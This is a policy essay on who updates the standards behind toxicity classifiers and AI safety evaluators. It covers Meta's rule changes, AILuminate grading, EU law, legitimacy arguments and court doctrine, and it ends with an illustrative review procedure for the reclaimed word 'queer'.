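Meta reported in May 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. That may be a real improvement for people whose posts Meta used to remove by mistake. But a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment is no better. Meta's rules had also changed, so leaving up a post that called gay people mentally ill no longer counted as a mistake.

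In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust to rule on disputed posts, criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, with no public information about whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. The board was defending a procedure and not simply asking for stricter rules, since in decisions published the same day it also upheld Meta's choice to leave up two videos that objected to transgender people's use of a women's bathroom and participation in girls' sport.

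The Oversight Board recommended that Meta study the new standard's effects on groups such as LGBTQ+ people and immigrants, report on them every six months, and remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its advice on policy, so the board couldn't reverse the new standard. The board could examine the standard only after it had taken effect.

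Meta publishes its rules and marks what has changed in each version, so outsiders could identify the new exceptions within hours. A change to a classifier's threshold leaves no such record unless the company describes it.

### Standards bodies and European law

MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies and universities, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. A working group of people from industry, research and civil society writes the standard. The first full version, released in December 2024, covered 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and sexual content. It used 24,000 prompts, and half were kept secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. A group of AI judges assessed the answers. Version 1.1 followed in February 2025 with prompts in French.

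Version numbers show that a standard has changed, which Perspective API's users couldn't tell from its scores. But AILuminate's grades can also change because the middle ones compare a system with a reference made from openly available models. A system is "good" if it produces 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "fair" if it produces up to 3 times as many.

Suppose a chatbot gives 30 unacceptable answers per 1,000 prompts and the reference gives 40. The ratio is 0.75, so the chatbot is rated "good". If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference that gives 15, the ratio becomes 2 and the same chatbot is rated "fair". That change would be sensible if the aim is to keep pace with what developers can achieve, but it wouldn't mean the public had become less tolerant of the chatbot's answers.

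European law puts more emphasis on keeping assessments up to date. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, it requires risk management throughout a system's life, with regular reviews.

The EU's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) describes how independent experts wrote the first draft after a consultation and a workshop with AI companies. The EU AI Office chose the experts, who could not have a financial interest in the outcome. The EU AI Office (2025) counted 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. These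 responses came from people and organisations that chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of Europeans.

The final code appeared in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months. However, the chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a company could follow it closely and still judge insults by an outdated standard.

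Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a company's evaluations are up to date. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, notes that the code requires disclosure to regulators and to businesses that build on a model, but only encourages companies to consider what they could tell the public. The coalition wants later versions of the code to give more guidance on public disclosure.

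The Digital Services Act covers more of what toxicity classifiers do. Each year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks such as illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. They must also assess these risks before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on them. Independent auditors check their compliance annually, and the companies publish versions of the assessments and audits.

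The Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal speech to other European and national laws, so elected legislatures decide part of the standard. Platforms set their own rules for speech that is legal but offensive. They must report how accurate their automated moderation is, but a classifier can apply a platform's rules accurately even when those rules no longer match what people find offensive. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act requires companies to check for this mismatch.

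### Decisions that nobody announces

A published standard still leaves many choices to people it rarely names, such as the person who writes the judge's prompt. Zhang's tests on HarmBench showed that a different prompt can nearly triple the share of answers that count as harmful, even with the same definition of harm. An engineer could make that kind of change in an afternoon, and it might not appear in a company's public document. OpenAI states that the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction.

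The firm that recruits raters also influences who judges a joke or an insult, because it decides where to advertise, what to pay and whom to screen out. Requiring participants to read English, as OpenAI did, excludes most people in many countries. If the firm changes how it recruits between two rounds of labeling, its client may mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in social norms.

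Suppliers can also withdraw. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a toxicity detector. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned. A client that loses its supplier has to find new raters, who may label the same material differently even if they get the same instructions.

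Model providers decide how long a judge remains available. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 in 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 15 days for GPT-4o. These notice periods applied to ChatGPT, not to the service developers use to run models automatically. OpenAI's *Changelog* points to a separate list of planned retirements for that service. Fifteen days is enough to compare the old judge with a replacement if a team has a saved anchor set, but a team that still has to collect human labels will probably run out of time.

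Providers sometimes change a model by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two ChatGPT settings. It also did the same to a third setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February. Anyone who used that setting to grade text had a different judge for 25 days, even though nobody had decided to change the standard.

An evaluator's verdict can determine which model the public gets. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The decision may well have been right, but a monitor with a different threshold might have flagged a harmless model or missed a real problem, so whoever set the threshold had a say in the release.

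### How often change follows public opinion

None of the main bodies appears to have a rule about how much evidence a change needs, so the table shows what each relied on most recently.

| Body | Who can start a change | Evidence behind recent changes | Who has a say | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Any employee | Feedback, problems in testing, new products, one study of preferences | Staff, the public through feedback, about 1,000 participants in 2025 | Full text and notes on changes |
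| Anthropic | The company | Trouble applying old rules to new cases | Staff, outside reviewers, Claude models | Full text |
| Microsoft | The company | Expert advice, concern about control of AI | Experts, then anyone for six weeks | Draft, with a revision to follow |
| Meta | The company | Political and religious debate | Unknown for the 2025 change | Full rules with changes marked |
| MLCommons | Its working group | Members' expertise and test results | Members from industry, research and civil society | The standard, sample prompts and grades |
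| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Expert drafts and written submissions | Companies, researchers, civil society | Drafts and final code |

Only two of eight decisions by the four companies drew openly on a recruited sample of the public. These were OpenAI's September 2025 revision and Anthropic's 2024 addition on disability, and in both cases the company chose which findings to use. The other six were OpenAI's three other revisions, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, Meta's new rules, and Microsoft's draft. None of the eight cited a survey showing that people's views had changed since an earlier survey.

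These eight are the best-known cases, not a complete list, and companies may have private surveys that influence their decisions. Public complaints can also prompt a revision, even without a survey. They show that some people object strongly, but finding out how many do takes a survey.

Such evidence is scarce partly because researchers rarely repeat studies. OpenAI has published the data from its 2025 exercise, so a research group could show the same prompts and answers to a similar set of people today. With a retest group to measure how often individuals change their answers anyway, it could find out whether views on political or sexual content have changed since then. This would cost far less than designing a new exercise, and could give OpenAI evidence of a change in what people want, which it had for none of its four revisions.

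## What makes an update legitimate

An update is legitimate when someone entitled to change the standard does so for stated reasons, through a procedure that the people affected can inspect and contest. Even if a research group repeated OpenAI's 2025 exercise and found that people had become more tolerant of sexual content, OpenAI would still have to decide whether to change its rules, and its users could ask what entitles a company to decide for them.

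### Three separate questions

Suppose a platform stops removing jokes about wheelchair users. Critics might say that such jokes are wrong, that most people still object to them, or that the platform should not have changed the rule without asking anyone. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others.

A survey could show that most people now accept the jokes, but majorities have been wrong before. A fair vote on the rule could go either way, so it doesn't guarantee the right result. An engineer who quietly restored the old rule might make the right choice, and even a popular one, without giving anybody a chance to object.

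*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes two kinds of reason for accepting a decision we disagree with. We defer to a surgeon because she probably knows better, and we accept an election result because the procedure was fair. Schuster and Kilov argue that training an AI system on thousands of people's moral judgments gives us neither kind of reason to accept the system's decisions.

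The claim that such a system is more likely to be right depends on Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. If each of 101 raters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%, and adding raters lowers it further. Researchers can check whether a blurry photograph shows Barack Obama, but they can't independently check a contested moral label, so they can't tell whether their raters are right more or less than half the time.

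Labelling isn't much like voting. In a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list, voters know what they are choosing and can argue about it first. People who label hundreds of invented patients don't know what rule a model will learn from their answers, and neither do raters who label posts for a toxicity classifier.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this criticism confuses choosing a standard with implementing it. Collecting labels is a way of putting a standard into a machine, and either experts or the public can choose that standard beforehand. The distinction is right, and it means that retraining on a new panel's answers can't by itself make an update legitimate. Someone first has to decide that the panel's opinion should set the standard.

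### The argument for a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process. They start with two popular alignment targets, human intentions and the ideal of being helpful, honest and harmless. Both leave too much open for systems that work in many settings and affect people other than their users. The word "harmless", for instance, doesn't settle whether a joke about a religion does harm.

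Gabriel and Keeling also think both answers have the wrong kind of justification, and they warn of "unjust value imposition or even domination". People in a diverse society disagree about what is valuable, so a developer can't justify a standard to them by pointing to its own moral views. A fair process gives people who lose the argument a reason to accept the result.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to find the true moral theory. DeepMind (2020) describes three ways to look for such principles. Developers could build on beliefs that people around the world already share, perhaps including human rights. They could combine individual views by voting or a similar method. Or they could ask people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance",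 without knowing their own position.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. But researchers can hide a participant's position in an experiment much more easily than her own identity, since someone judging an insult to Muslims can't forget whether she is Muslim.

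One difficulty for Gabriel and Keeling is deciding who counts as affected. A rule about an anti-gay slur affects gay users, people whose posts it removes, and anyone who later uses a chatbot trained on the filtered text. Any list of participants favours some people over others. Steingrüber and Baum add that a process's rules, such as equal votes, rest on values that some participants may reject, and the process can't justify its own rules.

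A company might try to save effort by having a language model simulate the affected people. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that such simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested questions. It also points to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished between working out alone what others could accept and arguing with them.

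People may also disagree too deeply for any process to produce useful rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found conflicting proposals in Anthropic's public exercise. One was that AI should accept all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Steingrüber and Baum warn that rules limited to what everyone accepts may be too thin to decide real cases. Someone then has to fill in details that lack the agreement that justified the rest.

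Finally, whoever runs the process can capture it by choosing the questions, picking the participants and writing the summary. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people with more power, expertise and information inevitably have more influence in real institutions. According to the paper, a fair process can reduce conflict over who decides, but it can't make a poor measure accurate or a secret one public.

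These are good reasons to doubt that any process can be perfectly fair, but they don't support leaving the decision to one engineer. That is also a process, and it is less representative and even easier to capture.

How elaborate the update process should be depends partly on whether people can avoid the standard. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces people if everyone has to shop through it, but not if they can easily use another assistant or go to the shop themselves. A knitting forum can therefore use a simple process to change its rule on swearing. A change to a classifier that filters the training data for several major chatbots needs a much more careful one, because people can't opt out of it.

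### What a successor to Perspective would need

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a tool to replace Perspective API. Five are technical.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
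| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |

The other five concern governance. *Independence* means that the tool is open-source, free of any vendor's control and separate from the systems it evaluates. A company that owns both a chatbot and its judge can raise the chatbot's score by making the judge more lenient.

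*Transparency* means that outsiders can audit the model's weights, its training data and the labelling scheme. Researchers could measure Perspective's tendency to flag African-American English, but they couldn't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it.

*Legitimacy* means defining toxicity together with the affected communities, in an open and documented process that preserves their disagreements. *Accountability* means continuous audits by people independent of the tool's maintainers. The auditors' findings and the changes maintainers make in response should be public. *Sustainability* means spreading the funding across several institutions, so that no single one can end the service by leaving. Perspective was free, which encouraged users to rely on it and left them without an alternative when Google withdrew.

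Some of these aims conflict. Publishing who the raters were and scoring posts in context both require more personal data, often about people who already face abuse. Hartmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their archive by releasing scores and record numbers without the texts. Independence also costs money, and research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

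Ohnesorge (2025) argues in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that supporters of fitting measures to people's values have failed to show that successful measurement leaves enough freedom to do so. If only a few definitions of toxicity can produce a reliable score, for example, a community can't choose freely among definitions and expect the tool to work.

Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets even the requirements for reproducibility and validity together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Guard models with policy prompts let users supply their own definition, but users rarely track versions of their prompts.

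Some of this governance already exists elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group, numbers each version of the tests in its evaluation software, and Meta transferred the Dynabench project to MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Nobody has yet built a toxicity tool that meets all ten requirements, or estimated what it would cost. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and want affected communities to check it.

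### Disagreement without consensus

Hartmann and colleagues write that "legitimacy does not require consensus." They want developers to record systematic disagreement and pass it on to users instead of averaging it away.

| | Group members who object | Others who object | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Post B | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |

An evaluator that stores only the overall figure treats posts A and B the same. But post A divides both groups equally, perhaps because it is ambiguous, while post B looks like an insult that mainly its targets recognise.

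Hartmann and colleagues are right to reject consensus as a condition for a legitimate update. Requiring it would let any one participant keep an old standard in force, however many others had turned against it. Elections work without consensus because most losers accept the voting rules. People do need to agree broadly on how to decide, but that is much easier than agreeing on every verdict.

However, a record of disagreement doesn't make a decision legitimate by itself. A moderator still has to remove post B or leave it up. A company could publish the figures, note that 90% of the targeted group objects, and leave such posts up every time. The record becomes useful if the company has said in advance how it will weigh the two groups' views, and if people can appeal when it breaks its own rule. The company also has to protect its raters, because publishing answers by group could identify them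 when a panel includes only two or three members of a small community.

### How courts decide that a standard has moved

No written standard covers every case. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI model's objectives to an incomplete contract, which relies on laws and customs to fill the gaps. Courts have long filled such gaps, and they have to explain openly why they think a social standard has changed.

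The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing any. Since 1958, the Supreme Court has interpreted the phrase in light of "evolving standards of decency". *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) applied this test to Christopher Simmons, whom Missouri had sentenced to death for a murder he committed at 17. The justices first looked for objective signs of a national consensus.

| Evidence | What the Court found |
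| --- | --- |
| State laws | 30 states barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, including 12 with no death penalty at all |
| Practice | Only three states had executed anyone for such a crime in the previous ten years |
| Direction of change | Five states had abandoned the practice since 1989, and none had reinstated it |

The justices then used their own judgment. They reasoned that young people deserve less blame because they are less mature, more open to pressure and still forming their characters. They treated other countries' rejection of the practice only as supporting evidence. By five votes to four, they ruled the practice unconstitutional and abandoned the Court's 1989 decision to allow it. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, a 2008 case about the death penalty for raping a child, the Court confirmed that consensus alone doesn't decide the matter. Under the American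 test, judges therefore consider what people think separately from what is right.

The count depends on which states the judges include. In 1989, the Court considered only the 37 states with the death penalty, 25 of which allowed it for crimes committed at 17. By the same method, it would have found in 2005 that 18 of 38 states prohibited this. Instead, it also counted the 12 states without a death penalty, which produced a majority of 30 out of 50. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia objected to including them. A team that surveys people about a slur must likewise decide whether to count those who have never heard the word.

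*Textualism and the Eighth Amendment*, by federal appeals judge Hardiman, argues that the "evolving standards of decency" test gives judges "unbounded discretion" and has no legitimate origin. The test also makes changes hard to reverse. Once the Court bans a punishment, states stop using it, so their practice can no longer show that opinion has turned back. A state can still pass a law in defiance, as Florida did in 2023 when it allowed the death penalty for child rape. Platforms can create the same problem for themselves. If a platform removes every use of a word, it soon has no recent examples of the word's harmless use.

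Agreeing on a standard doesn't settle how to measure whether a case meets it. In 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) concerned a man with five IQ scores between 72 and 78, each with a margin of error, in a state whose limit was 70. The Court dismissed the case without saying how to combine the scores. News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026) reports that the vote was 5–4.

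The decency test itself is also being challenged. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the 2002 ruling "should be overruled" (Newsweek, 2026), and an earlier brief in the same case urged the Court to drop the test altogether (SCOTUSblog).

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, calls the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument". It first used the phrase in 1978, when it ruled against the United Kingdom over the birching of a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man. Many islanders supported birching, but the Court gave more weight to the standards that European countries commonly accepted. It reasoned that a punishment can be degrading even if the public approves of it.

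The European Court of Human Rights looks at national laws, treaties and international trends. If most countries agree, it tends to expect the others to follow, but otherwise it usually leaves each country more freedom, known as a wider margin of appreciation.

Critics complain that the Court applies this approach inconsistently. In 2002, it required Britain to legally recognize a transgender woman's gender, relying on an international trend even though European countries had no common approach. By 2010, most European countries allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, yet the Court let Ireland keep its ban on abortions for health and well-being. Other critics object that judges are imposing duties that governments did not accept when they signed the convention.

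Neither court treats an opinion poll as enough to change a standard. Both publish their reasons and dissents, so critics can identify the exact step they reject. A company could do the same by announcing what evidence will count before it collects any and explaining its moral judgment separately.

### A procedure for one contested word

These sources suggest an eight-step procedure, though none sets it out in full. A reclaimed slur is a good test of it because the right answer depends on who is speaking. "Queer" was a common insult for gay people for much of the 20th century. Many LGBTQ+ people now use it to describe themselves, but others still dislike it, especially older people who remember it as an insult. Suppose a platform's evaluator flags the word wherever it appears. The platform and all figures below are invented.

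1. **Trigger.** The platform has promised a review whenever moderators reverse more than 20% of the removals for one word. They have reversed 35% for "queer". This starts a review but doesn't decide its outcome.

2. **Evidence.** The team rescores its anchor set and finds that the judge hasn't changed. It then asks 400 people in each of three groups, matched to its 2020 panels, whether various uses of the word are acceptable.

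   | Use of "queer" | LGBTQ+ people under 50 | LGBTQ+ people 50 and over | Other people |
   | --- | --- | --- | --- |
   | Describing oneself | 92% | 78% | 81% |
   | Neutral use by someone else | 80% | 46% | 70% |
   | Insult | 4% | 3% | 12% |

In 2020, the figures for neutral use were 66%, 41% and 58%. Opinion has clearly moved in two groups, but chance could explain the five-point rise among older LGBTQ+ people.

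3. **Affected-group review.** An outside organisation draws 24 people by lot from volunteers. They include LGBTQ+ people of different ages, some who hate the word, and users whose posts the platform removed. They see the draft rule and discuss it with one another. They ask for one change, which is that calling a particular person queer against their wishes should remain a violation. The platform has to accept the change or explain in writing why it won't.

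4. **Published reasons.** The platform accepts it. The new rule allows self-description and neutral use, and still bans insults. The platform explains that the old rule silenced many of the people it was supposed to protect. It reports that 54% of older LGBTQ+ people did not accept neutral use, and explains that it had already promised to leave a word up when the targeted group is divided, unless the post attacks someone.

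5. **Notice.** The platform publishes the rule and test examples 30 days before it takes effect, so that other companies using the evaluator can prepare.

6. **Overlap.** For six months, both versions score the same posts and the platform publishes both results. The team also checks that the evaluator hasn't become more lenient about insults, as ShieldGemma did when researchers told it to allow reclaimed slurs.

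7. **Appeal.** A user can contest the verdict on a post, and anyone affected can contest the rule itself. People who had no part in writing the rule hear both kinds of appeal, and they can suspend the rule.

8. **Date for review.** The rule expires after two years unless the platform renews it with fresh evidence. The platform keeps examples of posts it removed, as well as posts it left up, so that a new panel can judge both.

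The company could still influence this procedure, since it pays for the panel and writes the draft. Choosing the reviewers by lot and allowing outsiders to suspend the rule would limit that influence but not remove it. The procedure is too expensive to repeat for every word, so a platform would need to review similar words together and save separate reviews for the most contested ones.

Companies and researchers have tried parts of it.

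| Step | What people have tried for AI evaluators |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Researchers have tested alarms for a changed judge. No major company has published a threshold for a changed norm |
| Evidence | Researchers have relabelled old comments, but without isolating a change of norm |
| Affected-group review | Members of targeted groups have labelled slurs, and companies have consulted the general public. No well-known case gave a targeted group a formal review of a new rule |
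| Published reasons | OpenAI and Meta have explained changes to their written policies, but without recording who disagreed |
| Notice | Microsoft published a draft code for comment before using it |
| Overlap | Researchers have rescored old outputs with a new version of Perspective. Few evaluators publish both sets of scores |
| Appeal | Meta's Oversight Board can overturn a decision on a post, but not a policy |
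| Date for review | Microsoft has promised one revision. No well-known standard of offence expires unless its owner renews it |

### Emergency changes

Some updates need to be made before a panel can meet. When "jacuzzi" became a way of abusing the journalist Ghada Oueiss, moderators could have added the new phrase the same day. The norm against abuse hadn't changed, so recording the update in a public log would have been enough.

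Changing the norm itself in an emergency is riskier. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Meta temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against the invaders. The public learned of the exception from a news report. Within days, Meta clarified that it didn't allow calls to kill a head of state. It asked the Oversight Board for advice on moderating posts about the war but withdrew the request before the board answered.

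A safer arrangement would let a named official change a rule immediately, as long as the company announced the change within a few days and let it lapse after, say, 30 days. Keeping the rule longer would require the full procedure. Without an expiry date, a company has little reason to reopen the question once the crisis has passed. Appeals on individual posts should continue throughout, since a hasty rule is more likely to contain mistakes.

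### Standards that differ between regions

In 2022, the singers Lizzo and Beyoncé each re-recorded a song after disability campaigners objected to the word "spaz", which is a much stronger insult in Britain and Australia than in the United States. A single worldwide label for the word, even an average, would be too strict for American audiences, too lenient for British and Australian ones, or both. An evaluator could instead keep a separate label and report a separate score for each region.

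Scores can differ even when standards don't, though. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, although nobody had decided that Hindi speakers should put up with more abuse. A real regional standard needs evidence from people in that region and a published decision, just as a worldwide one does.

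Posts also cross borders, so a platform could apply the standard of each reader's region. A song with the word "spaz" would then carry a warning in Britain but not in the United States. For insults aimed at a particular person, the target's region is a better guide, because the target suffers most of the harm and may live in a different region from most of the readers.

The European Court's approach suggests a limit on regional differences. The court gives countries some freedom where they disagree, but it ruled against birching despite local support. An evaluator could likewise vary its rules on swearing by region while treating threats against gay people as violations everywhere, even where most people tolerate such threats. If a platform adopts a regional rule on a government's orders, it should say so, because the orders aren't evidence of what people there think.
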